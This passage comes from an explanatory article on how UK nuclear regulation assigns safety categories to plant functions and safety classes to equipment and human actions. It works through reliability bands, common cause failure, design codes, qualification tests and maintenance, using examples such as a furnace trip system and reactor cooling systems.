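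Frequencies can be just as uncertain. ONR warns that claimed failure rates of around once in 100,000 years are likely to involve large uncertainties or rest on limited data. It therefore treats that figure as an approximate limit for design basis analysis, and asks inspectors to consider what would happen if the true frequency were slightly higher.

ONR says that analysts categorising functions should consider those near a boundary carefully and, where there is uncertainty, assume the more demanding category. The canteen example is consistent with this, since a dose of exactly 2 mSv leads to Category B. In the 2014 principles, ONR also advises inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to gain a small reduction and so meet a target, which would not make an unsafe plant safe.

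The laboratory example is compatible with this rule, even though a dose of 3 mSv ends up in Category C, because the operator knows that the estimate is likely to be too high. Its pessimistic assumptions all raise the calculated dose. The operator also keeps the 3 mSv figure and argues openly that Category B would be disproportionate. An inspector can test that argument more easily than a revised calculation that happens to give 1.9 mSv. If the operator cannot show that its assumptions are pessimistic, the function should stay in Category B.

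### What the 2026 draft could change

In the 2026 draft, ONR renames Target 4 as Risk Indicator 4 and keeps all of its basic safety levels. It replaces the basic safety objectives with higher regulatory focus levels, 0.5 mSv on site and 0.1 mSv off site, and stresses that these are not targets for operators.

ONR explains the new figures mainly in terms of annual doses in normal operation. For the on-site figure, it started from the 1 mSv a year in the code of practice on radiation at work. For the off-site figure, it considered the doses people near nuclear sites might receive and how accurately anyone can measure them. It uses the same two figures for faults.

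ONR's consultation document does not discuss the categorisation charts, so we can only infer how they would change. The upper reference lines can stay where they are, because the basic safety levels have not changed. If ONR redrew the charts, the lower lines would move to the new values. For on-site doses, this would probably have little effect on the categories, because 0.5 mSv is still well below the 2 mSv boundary between categories B and C.

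The new focus level of 0.1 mSv could be more awkward for the off-site chart, where that dose is already marked on the axis. Target 4 has no off-site level at 0.1 mSv, just as it has no on-site level at 2 mSv, so 0.1 mSv may well be the off-site boundary between Categories B and C for functions in frequent demand. If it is, any off-site dose large enough to count as significant would put a frequently demanded function in Category B or above. Category C would then apply only to rarer demands or to functions that qualified through their on-site dose.

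ONR could avoid this by moving the boundary to a higher dose, but some functions would then fall from Category B to C without any change in the plant. It could also leave the charts unchanged, since they are only indicative and the next scheduled review of the guide is in May 2028. In the meantime, an operator whose own charts use the old objectives as a lower limit will have to decide whether to update those charts.

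## Assigning equipment and human actions to classes

Once the operator knows a function's category, it assigns a class to everything that delivers the function. In TAG 94, ONR uses the three classes that it recommended in its 2014 principles:

- Class 1 is for any item that forms a principal means of fulfilling a Category A function.
- Class 2 is for any item that makes a significant contribution to fulfilling a Category A function, or forms a principal means of ensuring a Category B function.
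- Class 3 is for any other item that contributes to a categorised function.

An item's class therefore depends on the function's category and on the item's prominence, meaning how much the plant relies on it to deliver the function:

| Category of the function | Principal means | Significant means | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| B | Class 2 | Class 3 | – |
| C | Class 3 | – | – |

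ONR leaves three cells in the table blank, but the definition of Class 3 is broad enough to cover them. For example, a third means of delivering a Category B function still contributes to a categorised function.

Equipment that prevents faults in normal operation is usually in continuous or frequent use, so the operator should at first treat it as a principal means. The prominence of equipment that responds to faults usually depends on its position in defence in depth, and often on the order in which the systems act. How often the plant needs the function does not count again here, because the operator has already used it to choose the category.

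ONR expects new plant to achieve the classes in the table. These classes are also the modern standard for reviewing or modifying older plant, and an operator who departs from them needs a robust argument that the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. Functions that deal with design basis faults are normally in Category A or B, so the measures for those faults typically include Class 1 and Class 2 equipment. Class 3 equipment can provide further defence in depth.

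### The furnace and its layers of protection

In ONR's furnace example, cutting off the power after overheating is a Category A function, because the furnace could otherwise rupture and fatally contaminate the operator. The trip system and the bursting discs are only two of the measures against this accident:

| Measure | What it does | Role | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-temperature trip | Detects overheating and cuts off the power | Principal protection | 1 |
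| Bursting discs | Relieve the pressure if the trip fails | Second line of protection | 2 |
| Fire alarm or air monitors | Warn the operator to leave | Mitigation | 3 |
| Filtered containment cell | Holds back material that escapes from the furnace | Mitigation | 3 |

The trip's class applies to the whole chain, from the temperature sensors through the signal processing and trip logic to the contactors, the heavy-duty switches that disconnect the supply. If the contactors stuck closed, the supply would stay connected even with Class 1 sensors.

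The discs are in Class 2 because they are a second way of protecting against the same fault. The operator could also put them in Class 2 by treating pressure relief as a separate function, probably in Category B, with the discs as its principal means.

These two methods can give different answers. If the furnace overheated every month and the trip failed once in 1,000 demands, the plant would need the discs about once in 80 years. Pressure relief would then probably stay in Category A, because its failure could kill someone, and the discs would be in Class 1. An operator who ranked the discs only as the second line would put them in Class 2. For frequent faults, it is therefore worth checking the result by both methods.

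The trip also has to be independent of the fault it protects against. Suppose it shares a thermometer with the control system. If the thermometer reads too low, the control system overheats the furnace and the trip does not operate. According to ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, a trip like this should receive no credit unless the operator can show that the shared part cannot prevent it from working.

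### Choosing the principal means

If there are two means of delivering a function, ONR normally expects the operator to identify one as the principal means, though the operator has some freedom to choose which. Otherwise, an operator with two cooling systems could describe each as making a "significant" contribution to a Category A function. Both would then be Class 2, leaving no Class 1 equipment for a function in the highest category.

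An item that serves several functions takes its class from the function with the highest category. For example, a pump might circulate water for routine cleaning, a Category C function, and also be the principal means of cooling fuel after a fault, a Category A function. The pump has to be in Class 1, because its routine use does not make its failure after a fault any less serious.

This rule can give too low a class if the operator applies it without considering prominence. Suppose a valve is a third-line means of delivering a Category A function and the principal means of delivering a Category B function. It would be in Class 3 based on the Category A function but Class 2 based on the Category B function. The safer approach is to work out the class for each function separately and use the highest. This is also consistent with the definition of Class 2, which the valve meets.

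### How reliable each class should be

ONR links each class to a range of reliability, measured by probability of failure on demand (pfd) for systems that respond to faults and by failures per year for systems in continuous use. A pfd of 10⁻³ means one failure in 1,000 demands.

| Class | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per year in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
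| 2 | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² |

For analyses that need an hourly failure rate, ONR divides the annual figure by 10,000, slightly more than the number of hours in a year, so Class 1 becomes 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A value on the boundary between two classes belongs to the higher one.

The weakest pfd in each system's band can be used to estimate how often the furnace would rupture. As in the earlier calculation, 0.1 overheating faults a year and a trip pfd of 10⁻³ leave 10⁻⁴ demands a year on the discs. If the discs have a pfd of 10⁻², the furnace ruptures 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in a million years. Systems with lower pfds would reduce the frequency further. The multiplication is valid only if the trip and the discs fail independently.

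If a system's reliability falls outside the band for its class, ONR expects the operator to investigate and justify the difference, perhaps using PSA. A Class 3 alarm with a claimed pfd of 10⁻³ might have an optimistic reliability estimate, or the plant might be relying on it far more than its class suggests. A Class 1 trip with a pfd of 10⁻² may need a better design. Changing the class on paper would remove the mismatch without making the equipment more reliable.

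When equipment runs only part of the time, ONR normally expects the operator to calculate its failure frequency as if it ran continuously. Otherwise, a control system that would fail once in 20 years of continuous running, but runs for only a tenth of the time, would appear to fail once in 200 years. That would move it from the Class 3 band to the Class 2 band just because it was often switched off.

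ONR also limits the reliability an operator can claim for some designs, with separate limits for software. If a safety system shares components with an unrelated system, the operator should claim no better than about one failure in 10 demands unless it can justify a better figure. This allows for unexpected interference and for later changes to the other system that accidentally affect safety. If the reliability target depends on two independent systems, at least one should be free of any such influence.

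### Adjusting the first result

The table gives only an initial class. ONR then asks the operator to consider several other matters, without giving detailed rules for them.

Assigning a class also involves considering whether the item's own failure could start a fault or make one worse. A tank with only a minor function might burst and flood a room containing Class 1 pumps. Based only on its function, the tank would be in Class 3, but the operator may have to raise its class or protect the pumps from the water. Protective equipment can also cause harm by operating at the wrong time. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) gives the example of parallel pressure-relief valves. Adding valves makes it more likely that at least one will open when needed, but also more likely that one will open when it should not.

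These effects depend on the design and on how the item fails, so ONR usually considers them when classifying equipment rather than when categorising functions.

The time available after a fault can justify a lower class. Suppose a pump keeps a pond cool after other equipment has brought the plant under control. If the pump failed, staff could replace it within two days, and the water would take two weeks to reach a dangerous temperature. The plant relies less on this pump than on one whose failure would cause harm in minutes. ONR advises against a fixed cut-off, such as lowering the class of everything needed more than 24 hours after a fault. The operator should normally show in each case that it has enough time to restore the function before the consequences get worse. If the operator has already lowered the function's category for the same reason, it should not lower the equipment's class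 as well.

Supporting services, such as electricity, cooling water and lubrication, normally take the class of the system that depends on them. A Class 3 diesel generator, for example, would undermine a Class 1 pump that needed it. The exception is a service whose failure does not prevent the safety function. In some reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so losing power drops the rods into the core and shuts the reactor down. The shutdown function therefore gives no reason to put the electricity supply in Class 1. In the 2026 draft, ONR also warns against cross-connections that would let services for less important functions weaken those for more important ones.

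Where items of different classes connect, whatever stops a failure in the lower-class item from spreading must be in the higher class. For instance, the furnace's Class 1 trip might send its temperature readings to an ordinary display through an electrical isolator, which would prevent a short circuit in the display from disabling the trip. The display does not have to be in Class 1, but the isolator does, because the trip's independence relies on it.

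Finally, the operator checks whether the equipment is reliable enough to meet the risk targets. Suppose the principal means of delivering a Category B function is initially assigned to Class 2. If the fault occurs once in 10 years and the resulting accident must happen no more than once in 100,000 years, the system can fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. That reliability is beyond the Class 2 band, so the operator has to raise the system to Class 1 or add another system.

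The target for a single type of accident is stricter than the target for the whole plant because the risks add up. For accidents affecting the public, ONR looks for each fault sequence to stay below a tenth of the total frequency allowed for accidents of that severity. At the level ONR regards as broadly acceptable, any one fault sequence that gives someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv should happen less than once in 10 million years.

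The check on risk can also sometimes justify a lower class. ONR warns against assuming that a plant is safe enough just because every item has the class the scheme assigns.

### Classifying human actions

Human actions also deliver safety functions, and ONR expects operators to classify these actions by a method equivalent to the one for equipment. An operator can use a separate but similar scheme for human actions, or a combined scheme that classifies each complete safety measure.

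The 2026 draft favours the combined approach. ONR defines a safety measure as anything that delivers a safety function or contributes to it. It applies the three classes to these measures and expects human actions to have a class "in-line with the overall safety measure". Suppose an alarm and a worker who closes a valve by hand are together a chemical plant's principal means of delivering a Category B function. The whole measure, including the alarm, the valve and the worker's action, is then in Class 2.

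The combined approach makes it harder to leave the person out of the reliability claim. If workers failed to respond to one alarm in 30, the measure could not reach the Class 2 band, however good the alarm and valve were. The operator would have to improve the working arrangements, automate the valve or find another measure. The draft's very broad definition may be a drawback, because an operator could treat several loosely connected provisions as a single measure, which would make a weak one harder to notice.

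Whether an alarm is part of a safety system depends on how people use it. ONR treats an alarm as part of the control system if it sounds within the normal operating range and prompts a routine adjustment, and as part of a safety system if it sounds outside that range and prompts a necessary safety action.

ONR ranks the types of safety measure in order of preference:

1. Passive measures that need no control system, active safety system or human action.
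2. Engineered measures that start automatically.
3. Engineered measures that someone has to start by hand.
4. Administrative measures, such as procedures.
5. Mitigation, such as filtration.

An operator can still use measures lower on the list to add defence in depth. The order also does not determine the class, so a manual action could in principle be in Class 1. The operator would have to show that people will perform it reliably enough throughout the life of the plant. ONR describes the arrangements for this as usually very onerous, and suggests warning operators who choose manual action because they expect it to be cheaper. Under the draft, critical safety functions in power reactors should generally not need human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault, unless the operator can justify an exception.

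### Grouping systems together

The operator also has to decide what counts as one system. ONR's general rule is that a system should contain all the equipment needed to deliver a particular function in a particular way, including sensors, processing, actuators, supporting services and any duplicate channels. The parts are usually connected mechanically, electrically, hydraulically or pneumatically. Unconnected systems should usually have separate classes, even if they deliver the same function.

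Grouping too much equipment together can leave individual parts with too low a standard. For the furnace, an operator might combine the trip, discs, alarm and containment cell into a single system that prevents an overheating fault from releasing radioactivity. The whole system would have to be in Class 1, but the operator might then argue that each part can meet a lower standard because their combined reliability is high enough.

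Suppose each of the four parts has a pfd of 10⁻¹. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is within the Class 1 band. But the alarm and the containment cell do nothing to prevent the furnace from rupturing. Only the trip and the discs can do that, and both now fail once in 10 demands:

| | Separate classes | One combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating faults | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
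| Trip pfd | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ |
| Discs pfd | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Ruptures | 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻³ a year |

The furnace would rupture a thousand times more often, but the operator could still describe the combined system as Class 1. Even if the alarm and the cell worked, staff would have to deal with a ruptured furnace and a contaminated cell.

ONR therefore advises operators not to combine prevention, protection and mitigation in one classified system. In the 2014 principles, ONR also says mitigation should not be a substitute for prevention or protection.

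ONR deals with mitigation in the risk calculation by analysing the fault more than once. In one analysis, the mitigation fails and the consequences are severe. In another, it works, and the analyst judges the remaining systems against the less severe consequences. Two independent forms of mitigation, such as the furnace's alarm and containment cell, give four combinations of success and failure.

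Grouping separate systems can be sensible if they are close together or have similar features that make them vulnerable to the same event. For example, a single fire could disable two pumps in the same room. Treating the pumps as a group makes the analyst consider the fire, which should reduce the reliability the operator claims.

Grouping can also avoid an artificial distinction between identical items. Suppose a ventilation system has one fan running and another that starts automatically if the first stops. The standby fan responds to a fault, so it could count as a safety system while the running fan was only safety-related. ONR prefers to treat both as parts of one control system. The safety function then deals with what happens if all the fans fail.

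### Can two Class 2 systems replace one Class 1 system?

An operator may find two ordinary systems easier to buy than one of very high quality. Suppose each has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³, which is within the Class 2 band. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is (5 × 10⁻³)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is near the more reliable end of the Class 1 band.

Real systems often have something in common. They might use the same power supply, stand in the same room, contain the same type of component or depend on the same maintenance team. ONR lists these as functional, spatial, inherent and human dependencies. If a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both systems, and *p* is the pfd of each, the combined pfd is approximately:

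β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

The first term is the shared failures and the second is the independent ones. With β at 5%, the shared failures alone give 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the result for two fully independent systems. A third system helps very little if the same cause would also disable it:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Combined pfd, two systems | Combined pfd, three systems |
|---|---|---|
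| None | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 1.02 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

At 5%, the pair is within the Class 1 band, so the arithmetic does not rule out the replacement, but the pair would be inadequate if the safety case needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴. At 20%, the pair falls just outside the band. The operator will seldom know the true percentage with much confidence, because common cause failures are rare and each design is different.

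ONR does not normally accept replacing a Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems. It may do so if the operator has no reasonably practicable alternative and can show that the combination achieves the integrity of the original system. Replacing a Class 1 protection system with Class 2 protection and Class 3 mitigation needs an especially robust justification, because it weakens protection and relies on limiting the harm afterwards.

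Relying on two low-integrity systems also carries practical risks. If one is out of service for repair, the plant is left with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³. Over the years, staff may also forget that a modest-looking system is half of the plant's main protection. When an operator relies on several low-integrity systems, ONR looks for guarantees that none will knowingly be out of service when the plant might need it, and for measures to keep each system's importance clear throughout its life. The operator should use cautious reliability figures and assume that common cause failures are possible unless it can clearly show otherwise.

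The same problem limits claims for a single system with many duplicate parts. ONR expects a cut-off, which is the best reliability that anyone can claim for one system however many duplicates it contains. This is typically between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, the same range as the Class 1 band. Beyond the cut-off, the operator needs a second system that works differently. ONR expects more independence as the combined pfd falls:

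| Combined pfd needed | Minimum expectation |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² or higher, for faults outside the design basis | One good-quality channel |
| 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, or any design basis fault | At least two redundant means of comparable reliability |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Diverse means, with a detailed analysis of common cause failure |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | More diverse systems and more rigorous analysis, or preferably a design that does not need such a low figure |

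In the furnace example, the trip and discs have a combined pfd of 10⁻⁵, so they need to be diverse. An electrical trip and a mechanical disc meet this expectation well. The ranges lie on a sliding scale, and an operator can justify departing from them.

ONR does not require a fixed number of systems for each category. One Class 1 system may be enough for a Category A function, but a frequent fault may also need a Class 2 backup. Other principles can increase the number needed. For example, a civil reactor should have at least two diverse shutdown systems.

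### When protection matters more than prevention

Control systems can be too complex, and pipework and vessels too extensive, for an operator to build all of them to Class 1. ONR accepts that protective systems will then often have a higher class than preventive ones.

ONR illustrates this with a very low power experimental reactor, which researchers use to measure different patterns of neutron flux. Water acts as the moderator, slowing the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. The reactor has three systems for controlling reactivity:

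- A computer makes fine adjustments to the control rods during normal operation.
- If the primary protection system detects an unsafe condition, such as too many neutrons, it cuts off the power to the electromagnets holding the rods, which then fall into the reactor.
- The secondary protection system uses a different neutron signal and opens valves to drain the water.

Either protection system can shut the reactor down without the other. Controlling reactivity is a Category A function because of the risk to the operator. The computer is in essentially continuous use, so the initial result puts it in Class 1. If the operator can show that computer control is unavoidable and that Class 1 reliability is not practicable with such complex technology, it can move the computer to Class 3 and raise both protection systems:

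| System | Initial class | Possible revised class |
|---|---|---|
| Computer control | 1 | 3 |
| Primary protection | 2 | 1 |
| Secondary protection | 3 | 2 |

The reliability bands show why this can be reasonable. At the weakest end of each band, control failures in the initial arrangement occur 10⁻³ times a year, and the pfd is 10⁻² for primary protection and 10⁻¹ for secondary protection. The product is 10⁻⁶ uncontrolled faults a year. In the revised arrangement, the three figures are 10⁻¹, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and the product is the same.

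But the control system may now fail once in 10 years instead of once in 1,000, so the reactor will need its protection systems much more often. The calculation also assumes that the computer and the primary protection system fail independently, yet both use the same control rods, so a jammed rod could affect both. The secondary system is particularly valuable because it drains the water, which does not depend on the rods.

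The protection systems might need a high class anyway, because other faults could increase reactivity even when the computer is working correctly. ONR expects inspectors to check that the final classes are balanced across the levels of defence and still give proper weight to prevention. An operator can make the change by explaining in its scheme how to decide which means is principal, instead of adjusting the functions' categories.

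### When the second system to act has the higher class

The system that acts first is often the principal means, but not always. ONR's example is a pressurised water reactor that has shut down after a fault in a normal operating system. The fuel still produces decay heat, and removing it is a Category A function. The fault analysis has shown that the reactor needs two independent safety systems for this, either of which can remove all the heat:

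| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Pumps drive water around redundant cooling loops, with diesel generators for support | Valves open, then natural circulation carries the heat away |
| Order of use | First | Second |
| Reliability | Lower, despite the duplicate parts | Higher |
| Effect on the plant | Less thermal stress, so a return to service is easier | A large temperature or pressure change that may prevent a return to service |

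Normally, System X would be in Class 1 because it acts first, and System Y would be in Class 2. ONR says that reversing the classes may be acceptable. The operator has a sensible reason to try System X first because it is gentler, but the plant relies most on System Y, the passive system, to prevent serious harm.

The other options are less attractive. The operator could use System Y first, but that would put the plant through a severe transient after every such fault, including those that System X could have handled. It could instead try to raise System X to Class 1, but it may be difficult to make active equipment with pumps and generators reliable enough.

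The operator still has to keep System X reliable after the reversal. As a Class 2 system, it should fail no more than once in 100 demands, and if it failed more often, the plant would have to use System Y more often. The valves that start System Y, and whatever triggers them, have to be in Class 1 along with the rest of that system. The operator also has to show that a failure of System X cannot prevent System Y from working. For example, if a burst pipe in a pumped loop could block the natural circulation, the plant could lose both systems at once.

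## What each class requires in design, qualification and evidence

The operator gains the confidence required for an item's class by choosing a design code, controlling manufacture, testing the item in the conditions it will meet and maintaining it for decades. The effort can differ greatly, even between two pumps of similar size at a pressurised water reactor. One is a Class 1 pump that supplies cooling water after a fault, and the other is a Class 3 pump that circulates water through a filter, in a system where a leak would harm nobody.

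Rolls-Royce SMR has published many of the rules it applies to such equipment. According to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, UK regulators planned to finish assessing the design by December 2026. The rules therefore show how one designer interprets British expectations, but do not prove that the regulators accept that interpretation.

### Requirement, claim and evidence

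"Class 1", "one failure in 1,000 demands" and "built to a nuclear code" are easy to confuse, but they do different jobs in a safety case:

- The class is a requirement. It follows from what the plant needs, and it would be the same if nobody had built the pump yet.
- The reliability figure is a claim about a particular pump or system.
- Compliance with a code is evidence for the claim, and seldom enough on its own.

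For example, a manufacturer might build the cooling pump's casing to an excellent pressure code. That is good evidence that the casing will not burst, but little evidence that the motor will start.

Testing alone can rarely support a Class 1 claim either. To show with 95% confidence that a pump fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer would need about 3,000 consecutive demands without a failure. At one test a month, that would take 250 years. The operator therefore has to combine its own tests with evidence from design, manufacture and similar pumps elsewhere. In the 2026 draft, ONR expects the claimed reliability to take account of how novel the item is, how relevant the operating experience is to its new environment, and any uncertainty about its performance.

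Engineers often cannot calculate a plausible failure frequency for metal vessels and pipes in nuclear plants, because these rarely break apart. They rely mainly on established engineering practice, and use estimated frequencies only to see how much the result would matter.

### What changes from class to class

ONR states some expectations for particular classes, but often asks only that the effort match the class. The table shows where the operator has to propose the level of effort.

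| Subject | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of a single failure | Expected, with a justification if it is not reasonably practicable | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | ONR |
| Number of trains, or sets of equipment that can each do the job | Typically three | Typically two | Typically two for severe accident systems, otherwise case by case | Rolls-Royce SMR |
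| Codes and standards | Nuclear-specific, with a justification for any other | Same as Class 1 | Non-nuclear if no nuclear code is available | ONR |
| Qualification | Highest confidence; operator proposes the level | Intermediate; operator proposes the level | Lowest; operator proposes the level | ONR |
| Depth of substantiation, the demonstration that the design can do its job | Greatest; operator proposes the level | Intermediate; operator proposes the level | Least; operator proposes the level | ONR |
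| Independent review and inspection | Strongest case for it; operator proposes the extent | Operator proposes the extent | Weakest case for it; operator proposes the extent | ONR |
| In-service testing and examination | Codes and methods to suit the class; operator proposes the programme | Same approach, less demanding | Same approach, least demanding | ONR |

This freedom lets a small laboratory avoid a programme designed for a power reactor. It also lets two operators do very different amounts of work for the same class, and the inspector has to judge whether each has done enough.

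### Surviving a single failure

A system tolerates a single failure if no single random fault, anywhere in the system or its support services, can stop it from delivering its function. This must hold in every arrangement of the plant that the operating rules permit. One cooling pump cannot meet this test, however well made it is, and neither can two pumps on the same power cable.

Rolls-Royce SMR works out the number of trains by adding up what the plant might lose:

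1. One train has to do the job.
2. The initiating event might disable a second, for example if a pipe bursts beside it.
3. A random failure might disable a third.
4. A fourth might be out of service for maintenance.

The company typically provides three trains for Class 1, because it plans to maintain them during shutdown states when the plant does not need them. This saves the cost of a fourth train but makes the operating rules more important. If a pump broke down at full power, the plant would have no spare for a random failure during a fault, so the operator would have to limit how long the reactor could run in that condition or shut it down.

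The company counts leaks and blockages as well as failures of moving parts, and assumes they happen at the start of the event. It allows exceptions for massive passive structures, such as concrete water tanks. For Class 2, it adds trains where other design rules or the risk targets require them.

In TAG 94, ONR expects Class 1 systems to tolerate a single failure in all but exceptional circumstances. The filter pump does not need a duplicate for safety, although the operator might buy one to avoid interrupting production.

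Rolls-Royce SMR applies other design rules to both Class 1 and Class 2 measures. The measures must work for 72 hours without mobile equipment kept on site, and for 168 hours without equipment brought from elsewhere. Designers must also keep redundant trains apart. For the principal means of delivering a high-category function, ONR looks for different ways of detecting the fault. For example, the cooling pump might start on either low water level or high temperature, so that one misleading measurement could not stop it from starting.

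### Choosing the design code

A design code contains rules for matters such as permitted stresses, materials, welding and inspection. *Codes and Standards Topic Report* (Salisbury, 2025) lists the main codes for the Rolls-Royce design and 13 rules for choosing them. The reactor pressure vessel follows Section III of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Rolls-Royce also compared its quality management system against NQA-1, ASME's nuclear quality standard.

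Different ASME documents cover different parts of a pump's life:

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| Section III | Materials, design, fabrication, examination and testing |
| Section V | Examination methods that do not damage the item |
| Section IX | Welding |
| Section XI | Inspection in service |
| QME-1 | Qualification of active mechanical equipment, such as pumps and valves |
| Operation and Maintenance code | Testing of pumps and valves in service |

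The Class 1 cooling pump might need all six, while an ordinary industrial standard could be enough for the Class 3 filter pump. Salisbury lists several such standards for pumps but does not assign them to safety classes. One is BS EN ISO 5199, a specification for "Class II" centrifugal pumps, which is the pump industry's own label and does not mean nuclear Class 2. Another, BS EN ISO 9906, sets three grades of acceptance test for hydraulic performance.

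TAG 94 and the draft differ slightly on when a Class 3 item can use a non-nuclear code. TAG 94 allows this where no nuclear code exists or where using one would be disproportionate. The draft gives only the first reason so, read literally, it would require a nuclear code for the filter pump whenever one was available. The draft's general emphasis on proportionality makes that reading unlikely, but the final edition could be clearer.

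Both ONR and Rolls-Royce SMR try to avoid combining codes for one aspect of an item. The stress a code permits depends on that code's rules for materials and inspection. If a pump's designer took the higher permitted stress from one code and the lighter inspection from another, the pump might satisfy neither code.

### Materials and manufacture

The class determines how much evidence the operator needs to show that a material will last. For the filter pump, a supplier's certificate and a record of use in similar water may be enough. For the cooling pump, the operator might also trace each casting to its batch, test samples and examine material that has aged in representative conditions. ONR expects material data to come from representative samples, especially where a component has a principal role in safety.

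The need for inspection can affect the choice of material. ONR prefers forged austenitic stainless steel to cast because ultrasound passes through the forged steel better, which helps inspectors find hidden flaws. Designers should also avoid placing welds where inspectors could not examine them later.

During manufacture, the operator may ask an independent third party to check that the factory follows its procedures, and the item's class is a key factor in that decision. If an inspector finds a significant flaw in the cooling pump's casing, the manufacturer has to repair it by an approved procedure and keep a record. An informal repair might look sound, but nobody could show that it met the code.

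Pressure equipment also undergoes a pressure test after manufacture and again after installation. The test checks material strength and wall thickness. ONR warns against relying heavily on it to show that the equipment has no defects, since equipment can pass the test with a small crack that later grows.

### Qualification

Rolls-Royce SMR qualifies equipment in three steps. Engineers define the equipment's function and the conditions it will meet, establish that it can perform that function under those conditions, and preserve that ability during operation.

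The conditions an item must withstand depend on where it is and when the plant needs it, not on its class. The class affects how strong the evidence must be that the item will work in those conditions. A Class 1 pump in a separate building may never be exposed to hot steam, while a Class 3 system for severe accidents may have to work in very harsh conditions.

For a pump motor inside the containment building, the main conditions and typical tests are:

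| Condition | Possible damage | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Hardened seals and insulation, worn bearings | Heat the parts in an oven, then start and stop the motor many times |
| Radiation | Brittle seals and insulation | Expose the parts to a strong radiation source |
| Earthquake | Bent shaft, loose mountings, false signals from relays | Run the motor on a shaking table |
| Accident temperature, pressure and steam | Short circuits, swollen or leaking seals | Run the motor in a chamber that reproduces the accident over time |

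Engineers usually put the same specimen through the tests in roughly this order. The accident could happen in the plant's last year, so they need to know whether an old motor would survive it. A steam test on a new motor could miss a seal that fails only after decades of heat. The earthquake test comes before the steam test because an earthquake could cause the accident. After the last test, the engineers check that the motor still delivers enough power.

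Nobody can wait 60 years, the design life of the Rolls-Royce reactor, for a specimen to age naturally. Laboratories speed up thermal ageing by raising the temperature, and commonly use the Arrhenius equation to calculate how much faster the material ages:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the service and oven temperatures in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which describes how sensitive the ageing is to temperature. Suppose a seal will operate at 50 °C and the laboratory ages it at 110 °C. With an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolt, it ages about 277 times faster in the oven, so 79 days there represent 60 years of service.

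The result is very sensitive to *E*. If the true value were 0.8 electronvolts, the same 79 days would represent fewer than 20 years, only a third of the time the operator expected. A high oven temperature can also cause chemical changes that would never happen in service. For a Class 1 motor, the operator should therefore have good material data and perhaps a plan to remove and test real seals after some years.

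Engineers also add a margin to the test conditions, because production motors vary, instruments have errors and an accident could be worse than predicted. ONR expects type tests to be at least as demanding as the item's design limits, but does not give a figure for any extra margin. The operator has to justify one, usually on the basis of a qualification standard. Rolls-Royce SMR lists IEC/IEEE 60780-323 for electrical equipment and a companion standard for earthquakes. If the accident analysis is already very pessimistic, a large extra margin could make a suitable motor fail the test.

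A physical test is not always practicable. Rolls-Royce SMR also allows calculation, comparison with a similar item that has already been qualified, and experience from real earthquakes. Comparison takes little effort, but it works only if the differences between the items are harmless. A motor with the same casing as a qualified one but a new type of insulation could behave identically on a shaking table and still fail in steam.

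The company requires Class 1 and Class 2 items to remain fully functional during and after its design basis earthquake. Most Class 3 items do not have to, but the exceptions include those that mitigate severe accidents and those that help deliver Category A functions more than 72 hours after the earthquake. A Class 3 item that might damage more important equipment has to retain limited functionality. For instance, if the filter pump could fall onto a Class 1 cable, its mountings would have to hold even if the pump stopped working.

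A pass shows that a specimen of the design worked under the test conditions for the duration of the test. Later motors may differ from the specimen, so the factory has to control its materials and methods. A few successful specimens also cannot support a claim as precise as a pfd of 10⁻³. Qualification mainly reduces the chance that heat, radiation or shaking will disable all the duplicate motors at once.

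### Commissioning

Commissioning tests the installed equipment, because a pump that passed every factory test can still fail in the plant if somebody has connected it to the wrong supply or left a valve closed. Engineers test individual components first, then whole systems, and do as much of this testing as possible before introducing radioactive material.

Tests of the cooling pump would cover automatic starting, flow through the real pipework and operation on backup power. Engineers would compare the results with the assumptions in the fault analysis. If the pump took 20 seconds to reach full flow instead of the 10 assumed in the analysis, the operator would have to improve the pump or revise the analysis. For the filter pump, engineers might only need to check the flow, look for leaks and confirm that the alarm works.

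ONR also expects commissioning to provide baseline data. For example, vibration readings taken during commissioning can help staff recognise a worn bearing years later.

### Testing, maintenance and modification

The Class 1 pump is on standby most of the time, so a failure may go unnoticed until the next test. If such hidden failures occur at a constant rate *λ* and staff test the pump at intervals of *T*, its average pfd is approximately *λT*/2.

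Suppose the pump has a hidden failure once every 20 years on average. Its pfd is about 0.025 with annual tests, which is in the Class 3 band, and about 0.002 with monthly tests, which is in the Class 2 band. The test interval is therefore part of the reliability claim, and an operator who lengthens it to save money weakens that claim. The filter pump runs continuously, so staff would usually notice a failure from the loss of flow.

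Testing a pump more often does not always help, because each test causes some wear and may take the pump out of service, and a technician might reassemble it wrongly. Rolls-Royce SMR weighs these drawbacks, along with the radiation dose to staff, against the gain in reliability. It may use preventive and predictive maintenance for the most important equipment, and restore the least important only after it fails.

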